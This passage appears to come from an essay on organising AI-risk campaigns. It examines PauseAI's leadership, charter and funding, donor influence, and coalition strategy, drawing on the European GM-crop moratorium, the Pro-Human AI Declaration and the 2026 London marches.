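The sociologist Robert Michels thought that no constitution could keep leaders answerable for long. His *Political Parties* (1911) dealt mainly with the German Social Democratic Party, which was formally as democratic as any party of its time. Michels observed that hundreds of thousands of members could not make every decision together, so they elected delegates and hired officials. The officials learned about budgets, law and parliamentary tactics, while ordinary members had other jobs and were often grateful to leave the work to someone else. Officials also controlled the party's newspapers and the agendas of its congresses. Their livelihoods depended on the party, so they became reluctant to risk its survival by confronting the state. Michels called this tendency towards rule by a few the "iron law of oligarchy".

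Members kept their right to vote throughout this process, but they had little information of their own and nobody else to vote for. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an exception. The International Typographical Union, an American printers' union, had two lasting internal parties that regularly defeated each other. Officers who lost an election could go back to printing without losing much income. This suggests asking whether a campaign's critics can reach other members without the leadership's permission, and whether a defeated leader has another job to go to. Few campaigns have two parties, but a campaign can let any candidate write to its mailing list.

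Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward raised a different objection in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), a study of movements of the unemployed, industrial workers, black Americans and welfare recipients. They argued that poor people win concessions by disrupting institutions that need their cooperation, for example by refusing to work, pay rent or obey the law. Leaders who try to build a mass-membership organisation spend their time on recruitment and meetings instead. They also need money and recognition, which elites will provide only as long as the organisation keeps its followers quiet. In this account, even leaders who answer to their members can weaken the movement by putting its energy into the organisation.

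Gamson agreed that disruption helped, but the well-organised groups he studied were not less successful. Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 study of the American abortion-rights movement found that organisations with steady staffing were more stable, attracted more foundation money and were better able to use political openings. But *The Outcomes of Social Movements* includes a recollection of a peace group whose only paid employee spent most of his time raising money, most of which went on his own salary.

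How far the objection applies depends on what kind of power a campaign has. The Google staff who opposed Project Maven in 2018 could withhold their work, and a formal organisation that discouraged them from doing so would have given up that power. Most people who worry about AI do nothing that an AI company depends on. PauseAI uses protests to show how many people are concerned and how serious they are, according to da Rui and Fournes, and it leaves disruption to others. It therefore has less to lose from paid staff and committees than a group like Stop AI.

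### PauseAI's new leadership

PauseAI replaced a large volunteer leadership with a small paid one in a few months. Da Rui and Fournes write that before the change, a leadership team of around 20 people shaped its direction, and different members attended each meeting, so a decision could depend on who turned up. In November 2025 PauseAI listed its founder, Joep Meindertsma, as both chief executive and one of three board members. The volunteer teams that did the work were better defined than the leadership above them, because PauseAI required each team to have a leader and a document describing its responsibilities.

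The transition began in December. By February 2026 Maxime Fournes was PauseAI's chief executive, and Meindertsma chaired the board with the same two colleagues as before. The chief executive no longer had a vote on the board that supervised him. A copy of PauseAI's rules from March shows the following division of powers.

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive team | The chief executive and the directors of organising and communications, all paid | Set strategy, allocate money, coordinate the federation and choose campaign themes |
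| Board | Three people, with the founder as chair | Approve strategy, the annual budget and major changes of structure, but not intervene in daily work |
| Advisory council | Experienced volunteers, by invitation | Meet monthly, advise the executive team and raise concerns |
| Chapters | National, regional and city organisations | Run local campaigns, adapt shared ones and give their views on campaign themes |
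| Volunteers | People who sign up to help | Work in teams or local groups and send anonymous feedback |

The advisory council works on a principle of "disagree and commit". Its members may argue against a proposal, but they respect the executive team's decision once it is made. PauseAI's rule is to record each significant decision, including who made it, when and why. It keeps these records in an internal system, so their value to ordinary members depends on whether they can access it.

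An official who makes PauseAI an offer now has an obvious person to contact, and the executive team could reply within a day. Nobody at Seabrook had the authority to do that. Mirowsky and Ross's result suggests this should help PauseAI gain acceptance, although it gives no reason to expect a better offer. PauseAI had already begun to attract officials' attention under the old arrangement. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that the chapters delivered the most visible successes of early 2026, a London march and a conference at the European Parliament, and had largely planned them before the transition.

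### The charter and the chapters

The federation's charter (PauseAI, 2026) sorts local organisations into tiers. Its first version dates from 26 March 2026. The lowest tier is the local group, a loose set of people in one place who wish to campaign under PauseAI's name. A new group needs approval from the leader of its national chapter or from the organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. A chapter is an organisation that has shown it can maintain a core team and run sustained campaigns. PauseAI gives chapters more support than local groups and expects more of them.

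To become a national chapter of PauseAI, volunteers sign a memorandum of understanding and appoint a national lead and a communications lead. PauseAI sets targets for its chapters but allows for local circumstances. A chapter with up to 20 active members should bring in at least five new sign-ups a month, and one with more than 50 should bring in at least 20. Every chapter should also collect at least 20 signatures for PauseAI's statement each month and hold a public protest every quarter. If a chapter misses its targets for three months without explanation, the organising director contacts it, and the chapter may receive help to rebuild or may lose its status.

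All PauseAI chapters adopt the same values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. They may add to these founding documents but not contradict them. Chapters decide almost everything else themselves. The French chapter, for instance, ran its own campaign in municipal elections and collected pledges from candidates. This arrangement resembles what the political scientist Wendy Wong found in influential human rights organisations.

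The central body can enforce the common documents because it licenses the PauseAI name to each chapter and can revoke the licence. It is also taking ownership of chapters' web domains and social media accounts, although it had not finished by June 2026. Once the transfer is complete, a chapter that loses its licence could lose its public identity and its means of reaching supporters on the same day. Neither PauseAI's description of its structure nor its page for national groups includes an appeal procedure.

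Press enquiries also pass upwards. Local groups refer regional journalists to their national chapter, and da Rui and Fournes write that important or national requests go to the communications director. The page for national groups, however, makes each chapter's communications lead the main contact for the national press. The lead can take the call and consult the director, but a lead with an hour to reply would need to know which of them makes the final decision. XR's affinity groups did not have to consult anyone before they stopped the trains at Canning Town. PauseAI could not physically prevent such an action either, but it could immediately say that it had not approved it and stop any chapter responsible from using the PauseAI name.

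### What PauseAI's members can and cannot do

The code of conduct that every PauseAI member signs also gives members some protection. Anyone can report a breach to a designated safeguarding contact, and PauseAI's procedure for dealing with harm covers organisers as well as volunteers and participants. Members can therefore complain about a leader who harasses someone, but they have no comparable procedure for complaining about a leader who accepts a bad compromise.

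PauseAI's description of its structure mentions no elections and gives members and chapters no vote on the chief executive, the board, the budget or the common demand. It includes no procedure for them to remove a director and does not specify who appoints the board. Chapters have a voice through regular meetings with the organising director, but PauseAI Global pays the directors of the chapters it considers most important, so those directors would be opposing their employer if they opposed the executive team. The French chapter is in a stronger position because it has more than a hundred paying members and pays its own staff.

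One argument for giving members so little power is that it protects PauseAI's purpose. One of the founding directors of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's essay, estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. If those people could elect the leadership, they might turn PauseAI into a general campaign against AI. Da Rui and Fournes list this kind of drift as one of the main dangers to the movement, along with "entryism", in which outsiders join an organisation to redirect it. But limiting members' power also stops long-standing members from replacing leaders who have changed PauseAI's purpose themselves.

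In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one reader raised the second possibility with PauseAI, passing on the worry that skilled politicians or AI companies would take over the public support that campaigners had gathered. Companies might, for example, set up a sham body for self-regulation, use it to block their competitors and carry on with their own research. PauseAI replied that a clear demand, a balance of central and local power, and a watchful culture would make this difficult. On the capture of leaders, it pointed to its structure and to its leaders' commitment and integrity, but conceded that "there may be more we can do".

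Integrity matters, but the officials Michels described could become cautious without being corrupt. PauseAI relies on a three-member board, where two votes make a majority, to check a chief executive who drifts from its aims. Discussion among chapters is a less formal check. An Australian volunteer reported that someone at a meeting of national representatives suggested guidelines for ethical investment. Within minutes, a representative who had worked on climate change warned that companies could exploit the guidelines as they had exploited green labels. The discussion improved the proposal, but the representatives had no power to make the executive team accept their advice.

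Members can also leave, which is a real sanction in a movement that depends on volunteers. But around 200 people a month were applying to help PauseAI in 2026, so a few departures would not hurt it much. PauseAI controls its groups much more tightly than XR does, and gives its members much less control over their leaders. XR members can now call elections within their circles.

### The influence of funders

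When da Rui and Fournes published their appeal for money in June 2026, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in about three years, an average of under $200,000 a year. They said it needed at least $300,000 a year to survive, enough to keep the executive team and hold two training conferences. With about $1 million, PauseAI could fill more posts and expand in Asia, and with $3.5 million it could hire senior lobbyists and run paid advertising.

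The minimum is higher than the past average because PauseAI now has salaries to pay. Its earlier roadmap described what it would do with no new funding, which was possible because almost everyone was unpaid and it had around €90,000 in the bank. A paid executive team has to find the next grant, which gives donors leverage they did not have over a volunteer network that could survive a bad year by doing less.

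When PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute, its largest funder, in September 2025, it advertised paid posts for a policy director, a community manager and leaders of its British and French chapters. By the following June, a policy director was again among the people it would hire if it could raise $1 million. The two organisations want similar things, so the institute would have little reason to interfere at present. They could come into conflict if a government made an offer that PauseAI's leaders wanted to accept but the institute thought too weak, or the other way round.

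In June PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026. Its British chapter held a march in London that November, but a chapter can organise a march without paid global staff, so this does not show that the central body had found the money it needed. Da Rui and Fournes wanted a fundraising director so that PauseAI would never again be "one grant away from closing".

Researchers have looked for the effects of such dependence in older movements. *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, examined foundation grants to the black American movement. According to a University of Wisconsin reading list, *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, foundations gave most of their money to moderate organisations. "Channelling" refers to how such grants can steer a movement towards professional staff and away from confrontation.

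Foundations can make a movement more moderate without any group changing its views, if they fund moderate groups and those groups grow faster than the rest. A group may also tone down its methods because it hopes for a grant. Only the second process makes leaders less accountable to their members, and it is hard to tell the two apart from a list of grants. In her 2016 review of research on movement funding, Catherine Corrigall-Brown accepts that outside money can push groups towards less contentious action and more bureaucracy, but she also treats the money as essential. Jenkins and Eckert likewise suggested that professional organisations can help a movement keep what it has won.

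Money can also divide a national office from its local groups. In a 1989 study of the John Birch Society, a right-wing American organisation, Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman found that local groups need people who enjoy doing things, while a national office needs professionals and the money to pay them. Many of the national office's donors don't want to attend local meetings, and local activists may resent sending money to it. PauseAI has tried to avoid some of this resentment by giving small grants to local projects. Such grants make the chapters more capable, but also give them another reason to stay on good terms with the centre.

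Donors can sometimes demand changes that members cannot. One critic commenting on the June appeal refused to donate to PauseAI while it shared a name with PauseAI US. PauseAI later withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US, and a commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* suggested that a funder might bargain with the US group's director, Holly Elmore, to hand the name over to the international organisation. That funder would be deciding part of the movement's identity from outside it.

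### Education and lobbying in US charity law

American tax law affects what funders will pay for. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. In return, the charity may not support or oppose election candidates, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. Most such charities can replace this vague limit with a fixed one, which starts at 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable purposes in a year. A charity that spent $300,000 could spend up to $60,000 on lobbying, including no more than $15,000 on urging the public to contact legislators.

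Lobbying here means trying to influence specific legislation. A charity can hold a conference on the dangers of AI, publish a balanced study of a bill or picket a company without using any of its lobbying allowance. Treasury regulations treat a treaty that needs the Senate's approval as legislation only once the government starts negotiating it with other countries. Until then, asking the president to seek an AI treaty doesn't count as lobbying.

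Private foundations face a tax penalty if they earmark a grant for lobbying, although they can give a charity general support. Many prefer to fund research and education, which carry less legal risk. A campaign that wants to lobby without a spending limit can set up a second organisation under section 501(c)(4), but donors cannot deduct gifts to that organisation. If the two organisations share leaders, members need to know which board can dismiss those leaders and which organisation pays for the leaders' meetings with legislators.

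A group's tax status can determine which leaders receive a donation. One reader of PauseAI's June appeal was considering giving to PauseAI US instead because it was a 501(c)(3) charity. Most of the intended donation was in a donor-advised fund, an account whose holder has already taken the tax deduction and later recommends which charities should receive the money.

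## Choosing allies and the terms of the alliance

Even a well-run campaign rarely has enough members to put pressure on a government, so it looks for allies. Allies can bring supporters, money or access to officials, but they will not sign a demand that upsets their own members or donors.

Suppose the 20 groups that oppose the engineered grass want partners. Most of their members distrust all genetic engineering. The farmers' union has 30,000 members, some of whom grow other engineered crops, so it will criticise only this grass and ask only for a five-year moratorium. A company that sells ordinary grass seed offers money and knows the minister's staff, but it owns patents and will not join a campaign that attacks them. A consumer association would reassure moderate voters, but it has told its readers for years that engineered food is safe to eat and wants nobody in the coalition to suggest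 otherwise. With all three as partners, the campaign would be much harder to ignore, but it could say little more than that this grass might spread and that the minister should wait five years, and the 20 groups could no longer speak for the coalition when they gave the reasons most of their members joined.

How much the 20 groups give up depends on the terms of the alliance. If the allies agree only on their joint statements, each can still say what it likes under its own name. The groups give up much more if the union insists that no partner may call for a permanent ban anywhere.

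### From a joint event to a standing coalition

The political scientists Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy studied the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. In *Coalitions of Contention* (2006), they distinguished event coalitions, which organisations form for a single protest or lobbying effort, from enduring coalitions, in which they commit to working together over a long period. In Seattle, trade unionists and environmentalists opposed the same meeting without agreeing on how world trade should work. By 2001 the Teamsters, one of the unions, supported oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge that environmentalists wanted to protect. This disagreement came too late to affect the protest, but an enduring coalition on energy would have had to address it.

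An enduring coalition needs more rules than a joint march, because its members pool money and staff and have to trust each other to keep their promises. A signed statement falls between the two, since it outlasts a march but doesn't require its signatories to do anything more.

| Form | What members commit | Who decides | How it usually ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint event | Their presence, some costs and a demand for the day | The organisers | When everyone goes home |
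| Signed statement | Their name | Whoever drafts the text | Signatories lose interest or disown it |
| Standing coalition | Money, staff time and a common policy | A steering committee | The threat fades, the money runs out or an issue divides the members |

Suzanne Staggenborg's *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1986) explains why standing coalitions fall apart. She found that American abortion-rights groups worked together when they faced an unusual threat or opportunity. Once it passed, the groups had to look after their own memberships and budgets, and the coalition competed with them for both. Disagreements that had seemed minor also came back. Coalitions were easier to maintain if they had their own resources and did not use up their members'. David Meyer and Catherine Corrigall-Brown found a similar pattern in Win Without War, which American organisations formed in 2002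 to oppose the invasion of Iraq. After the invasion, many of them put their effort back into their usual causes.

A coalition campaigning for a moratorium is especially likely to lose members after it wins, because success removes the emergency. A coalition that wins a five-year halt may lose half its members in the first year and have nobody to defend the halt in the fifth, while its opponents will still be active because they have money at stake.

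Allies can prevent some quarrels by writing down the common demand, what each may say separately, who speaks for the coalition and how a member can leave. They should also decide what to do if an official offers one member what it wants and the others nothing, since Sabatier's theory suggests that they are most likely to split at that point. Signs of trouble often appear before any such offer, when members start describing the common demand differently to reporters, or one of them meets a minister without telling the rest.

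### Evidence on diverse coalitions

A politician learns little from another petition signed by the same ten groups. If a business association and a charity that normally fight each other both sign, she may conclude that support is broad. But unlikely partners take longer to agree and may settle on something vague.

Wiebke Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) tested whether diverse coalitions lobby more successfully, using data on coalitions active on 50 policy issues in five European countries. It compared coalitions that united different kinds of interest, such as businesses and non-governmental organisations, with coalitions of similar groups. Diverse coalitions did better on issues that attracted a lot of public attention, but on obscure issues diversity did not help and could even hurt. Broad support is more useful to a politician who expects voters to notice a decision than to an official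 drafting a technical rule that hardly anyone will read about, and reaching agreement among diverse members takes effort in both cases.

American studies have found more benefit from diversity. Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2020) examined thousands of bills in Congress and found that committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. The number of supporters and the size of their campaign contributions did not have the same effect. Most bills that committees take up still fail, though. Maraam Dwidar (2022) studied comments that organisations had jointly submitted on proposed federal regulations, and found that agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that contained several types of organisation. This seems to conflict with Junk's result, since most regulations attract little public attention. But Dwidar and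 Junk studied different institutions and measured diversity differently, so each could be right about their own setting.

None of these researchers could assign allies at random. Cautious business groups may join only coalitions that already seem likely to win, which would make diverse coalitions seem more effective than they are. The studies also deal mostly with ordinary laws and regulations, few of which would halt an industry.

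In an experiment for *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration, which they had edited to vary the size of the crowd and the protesters' behaviour. Large numbers and agreement among the protesters impressed the politicians most. An alliance tends to bring more people but less agreement, so a joint march probably gains more with a single clear demand than with a separate one from each group.

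Because AI now gets so much attention, Junk's result suggests that a broad coalition is better for making a public demand such as a pause. It also suggests that a smaller, more expert group is better for working on details, such as how much computing power a developer may use before a rule applies.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

In the autumn of 1996, Europe received its first shipments of American soybeans that Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary soybeans, so food companies could not easily avoid them. The timing was bad for Monsanto because that March the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, after assuring the public for years that beef was safe.

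Opponents of genetically engineered crops wanted different things. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth wanted to keep engineered organisms out of the environment. The Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers whose best-known leader was José Bové, objected to corporate control of farming, and some of its members destroyed engineered maize seed in 1998. Consumer organisations mainly wanted labels, so that shoppers could choose. In Britain, environmental groups, organic farmers and development charities united behind a "five-year freeze" in 1999. People who wanted a permanent ban could treat the freeze as a first step, and those who were unsure could use the time for research.

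British supermarkets set back genetically engineered crops more than most members of the campaign against them could have, though the supermarkets never joined it. Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), argue that the structure of the grocery business made this possible. A few chains dominated the market and sold much of their food under their own names, so customers who distrusted an ingredient also distrusted the shop. Activists picketed stores and encouraged shoppers to complain. In 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland promised to remove engineered ingredients from its own-brand products. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Tesco followed in 1999, because none wanted to be the last chain selling something its rivals had rejected.

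The European Union approved no new engineered crops from October 1998 until May 2004, though no law imposed this moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the Union had rules for labelling and tracing engineered products. Together with other reluctant governments, they had enough votes under the approval procedure to do so. Their condition also determined when the moratorium would end. The new rules took effect in April 2004 and approvals resumed the next month, while the United States, Canada and Argentina were challenging the moratorium at the World Trade Organization. Consumer organisations had won much of what they wanted. Several countries kept national bans, but groups that opposed the crops in principle had to carry on with fewer allies. Europe also went on importing engineered animal feed, and the new rules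 did not require labels on meat or milk from animals that had eaten it.

American campaigners built a similar alliance. In 2000 seven groups, including Friends of the Earth and the Organic Consumers Association, launched Genetically Engineered Food Alert. That September they announced that tests had found StarLink, an engineered maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells, but the campaign did not win a moratorium or, at the time, compulsory labels.

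Schurman and Munro attribute much of the difference to the industries the two movements faced. American grocery chains were less concentrated and relied more on manufacturers' national brands, so worried customers had less influence over them. Farmers had also adopted the crops quickly, planting engineered varieties on about half of the country's soybean land by 1999. Federal regulators had decided in 1992 to treat most engineered foods like any others, and American states could not block federal approvals the way reluctant national governments could block European ones.

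American campaigners did win when they could influence a powerful buyer. After McDonald's told its suppliers in 2000 that it did not want engineered potatoes, Monsanto stopped selling them. In 2004 the company shelved its engineered wheat, which many North American farmers opposed because they expected to lose customers in Europe and Japan. Many of these farmers grew engineered soybeans or canola themselves.

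Supermarkets alone cannot explain the outcome, because Europe and the United States differed in too many other ways. Without the beef scandal, shoppers might have ignored the activists. Still, the American alliance lacked an ally, willing or not, whose refusal to buy would hurt the seed companies, though it was not obviously narrower or less skilful than the European one.

### The New Orleans meeting and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

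Groups that worry mainly about AI causing human extinction have a strong reason to seek allies. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people from the American left and right to a meeting at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. The agenda in the institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) gives the dates as 26 to 28 January, and the institute's copy of the resulting declaration is dated 28 January. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) places the meeting in early January, but the agenda is the better source.

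Max Tegmark had invited many of the guests himself, and some had attended a trial meeting in Manhattan. According to Nguyen, nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its work on the future of AI, said the companies' views had dominated other conferences because of their size and money.

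Participants started with a draft preamble, written by the institute, and a list of principles under five headings. Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, describes discussions about wealth and power, human dignity, and privacy, with the declaration introduced at the end. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but could not attend. Nguyen reported that at least 94% of the participants approved every position that made it into the final text. Because the organisers chose the guests and the text was drafted in advance, this agreement is less surprising than it sounds, but it still included people who had spent years campaigning against each other.

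The institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March. It contains 33 principles (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*), including denying AI legal personhood and holding executives criminally liable if they are responsible for certain serious harms. Supporters ranged from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Progressive Democrats of America to the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could have pressed lawmakers on child safety alone, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some of her union's political opponents joined in.

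The institute also paid for a poll in which a clear majority of voters backed the principles, from 69% for preventing AI monopolies to 80% or more for keeping humans in charge. But people can approve of 33 principles one at a time without caring much about any of them. A bigger worry for anyone who wants a halt is that the declaration is, in the terms used for coalitions, a signed statement without a common demand. The draft contained a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it was safe and strong public support, but this was one of more than 30 principles. A legislator could vote for labels on chatbots, tell voters that she was carrying out the declaration and never mention superintelligence.

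Readers cannot always tell whom a signature commits. The institute at first listed the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, as a signatory, and Nguyen repeated the error and later corrected it. The signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

The Daily Perspective's *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) objected to the secrecy, arguing that people who complain about a small group deciding the future of AI behind closed doors should not do the same. The article is a weak source, since the site generated it with AI and misdated the meeting by a year, but the argument does not depend on its facts. Secrecy probably made the meeting possible, because a conservative who had to defend the guest list to supporters beforehand might have stayed at home. Once a text exists, there is less reason to hide who wrote it, and the members of an organisation that signed it have a reasonable claim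 to know. Nguyen wrote that the list of attendees remained private, but the organisers' own agenda page names about 100 people, including event staff. Those named include employees of the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has a similar name, is more tightly organised. It has salaried leaders and a steering committee of five organisations: the research institute Mila, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact, Project Liberty and the Future of Life Institute. Founders of the last three also co-founded the coalition. A committee this small can decide quickly on behalf of more than 50 members, and on Staggenborg's evidence its own budget should help the coalition last. But the coalition has taken on a lot besides policy, including designing "pro-human" AI systems and creating demand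 for them. Members who want to build better AI may find it hard to work with anyone who wants to halt its development.

### The joint marches

A joint march requires less of its partners. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK marched through London with Pull The Plug, which campaigns mainly on present harms, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. The invitation to PauseAI's *March Against the Machines* described it as the first coalition march of AI activist groups. The groups jointly demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle.

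The alliance increased turnout. PauseAI counted more than 300 marchers, and Pull The Plug put the day's total, including an assembly afterwards, at 500. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen people, according to Transformer. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer's account, describes marching with "thousands", but no other count supports that figure. Global Action Plan, which was coordinating demonstrations against data centres that weekend, also backed the march, and participants often told Transformer they were worried about data centres and water use.

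Unity was harder to achieve. One guest speaker had won a court case against Apple over its App Store prices and barely mentioned AI. A marcher who had come because of the risk of extinction complained afterwards that the event had felt like a generic protest against big technology companies, and blamed the speakers more than the crowd. PauseAI's leaders later wrote that people worried about current harms had come to support a pause at the assembly. Another participant disputed this, saying that small groups had only listed their concerns and that the organisers had settled on the pause before the march began.

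In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter called the march a success for coalition-building and noted its national press coverage. Some PauseAI volunteers argued that sharing a platform had few drawbacks and had introduced new people to the risk of extinction. That is plausible, but a head count at the march cannot show how many of those people later supported a pause.

By November the two groups were marching separately. PauseAI held a march in London, and two weeks later Pull The Plug held another with Extinction Rebellion, which one of Pull The Plug's founders had helped to start. The groups may not have quarrelled, since an event coalition doesn't oblige its members to hold the next event together. Separate marches let each group choose its own speakers, but officials saw two crowds with different messages instead of one larger crowd.

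An event can have many partners and still draw few people. Irreplaceable's October walkout had 18 partners, but only about two dozen people came to its San Francisco rally. An organisation that agrees to be listed as a partner may do little to get its members to attend, so a campaign should ask each partner how many people it will bring.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for a decision that people agree on while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Judges reach one when they agree on who should win a case but not on a theory of justice. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed the same approach for experts who disagree about whether to concentrate on AI's present harms or its long-term dangers. Stix and Maas recommended it when the disagreement is unlikely to be resolved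 soon and the practical problem is urgent.

Stix and Maas's best-known example of agreement despite deeper differences is the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters held very different religious and political beliefs. They also compared three groups of experts. Opponents of missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals, cultivated links with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA. Nanotechnology researchers spent the early 2000s arguing publicly about what the technology could do, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to influence policy. Three selected cases cannot prove that unity works, and all three concern specialists, who can keep to an agreed line more easily than a mass movement can.

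The proposal also rests on the claim that the two sides' interests overlap. Surveillance and automated weapons may grow more disruptive as AI improves, and a society already in turmoil would be less able to deal with a more dangerous system. Even someone who cares only about the long term would then have a reason to work on present harms.

By the autumn of 2026, some groups that had concentrated on present harms were moving towards the same policy as PauseAI. In mid-September, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a "pause", Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, argued in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the public should believe them about the danger but not trust them to regulate themselves. On 29 September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium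 on developing, deploying and selling the most advanced AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The organisations work on issues such as labour rights, racial justice and the environment, and the statement mentions fraud, surveillance and lost jobs alongside the threat to human existence.

The full text, in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), sets five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

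- independent bodies certify advanced models before release, including their containment and shutdown mechanisms;
- companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests;
- companies must prevent human rights and environmental harm, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability;
- governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control;
- governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

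PauseAI UK wants a pause until people know how to build powerful AI safely. If researchers worked that out tomorrow, PauseAI UK could accept an end to the pause, but the signatories of the September statement would still be waiting for environmental checks and criminal liability. Allies who leave their reasons out of an agreement have to confront them when deciding whether its conditions have been met. European governments avoided this problem in 1999 by choosing a condition that anyone could check, though many activists thought it too weak.

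The signatories also asked investors to stop financing advanced AI and to use their influence over the companies. Investors who agreed could play a role similar to that of supermarkets in Europe, without having to share anyone's views about extinction.

Allies can also disagree about how to enforce a law they won together. Spitfire News attended a New York town hall held by Humans First, whose organisers include left-wing activists and Trump supporters. Nearly everyone in the audience raised a hand when asked if they were worried about mass surveillance. Yet Humans First supports a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission before a child could open an account with a companion chatbot. Enforcing it would probably mean checking everyone's age, which critics call a form of surveillance. Spitfire News objected that left-wing campaigners would help to pass such laws and then have no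 say in how Republican officials applied them. Partners can reduce this risk by specifying in a joint bill who enforces it and what data they may keep, but they have to discuss some of their differences to write those clauses.

### The risk of losing control of a broad movement

Alliances that leave their reasons vague are easier for others to take over. A reader who supported campaigns for a halt passed this worry on to PauseAI in 2026. The argument was that most supporters do not follow the details closely enough to object when more skilled politicians or companies start to direct them. Even if a campaign won a global treaty, the treaty might exempt the largest companies' own "safety research". On this argument, campaigners should either negotiate in private, where there is less to take over, or hold back unless they can defend what they build.

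The argument's historical example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 after farmers and merchants complained about railway rates. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railways came to favour federal regulation as a way to limit competition. Other historians disagree, including Albro Martin, who argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the commission kept rates so low that it starved the railways of investment. Whether the railways captured the commission is therefore too uncertain for the example to support the argument well.

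In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a subtler danger than infiltration. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Similarly, a large AI company could sincerely back a rule written by campaigners because only large companies could afford to comply with it.

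PauseAI accepted that the danger was real. Besides pointing to the safeguards it sees in its own structure and charter, it said that policy organisations could study each serious proposal for loopholes before the movement backed it. It also said that public concern about AI was growing anyway, and that if nobody organised it around a pause, whoever arrived next could use it. Another reader said that even a captured regulator might slow the race between companies. The reader who had relayed the worry replied that, on the argument's own terms, it might instead entrench those companies or leave China alone in the lead.

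The second answer is more persuasive because it requires PauseAI to show only that its movement is safer from capture than unorganised anger would be. But it supports organising people around a specific demand more than it supports the broadest alliances. The Pro-Human AI Declaration has 33 principles, which give a politician far more ways to claim its supporters' backing than a demand to stop training more powerful systems does. It is also easier to see when someone has dropped that one demand.

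Campaigners can look for signs of capture in what their allies ask of them. An ally may ask them to support an exemption that only the largest companies can use, or a moratorium whose end depends on a body that those companies fund. A new ally may also be enthusiastic about the campaign's supporters but keep asking the campaign to postpone the common demand.

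## Running an international coalition for a treaty

If 20 groups oppose an engineered grass that can seed itself across borders, the grass could still spread into their country after they win a ban there. They would need a treaty, and dozens of governments would have to agree on its text. Only local groups know which minister to see in each country. But if the Kenyan group asks for a full ban and the Canadian group asks for one that exempts research farms, the diplomats will probably write in the exemption. The campaigners also need some governments as partners, because only governments can call a treaty conference and vote on the text.

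### The working parts

A treaty campaign usually has national members, a steering committee and a small staff. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which began in 2007, has written rules for all three. According to ICAN (2025), a steering group of eight to 12 partner organisations sets policy and oversees the money, and an executive director runs the staff and answers to the group. Each partner in the group has one vote, whatever its size. The group tries to reach consensus but can decide by simple majority, and in an emergency it can decide by email within 72 hours. The Clamshell Alliance had no comparable procedure when New Hampshire's attorney general made his offer.

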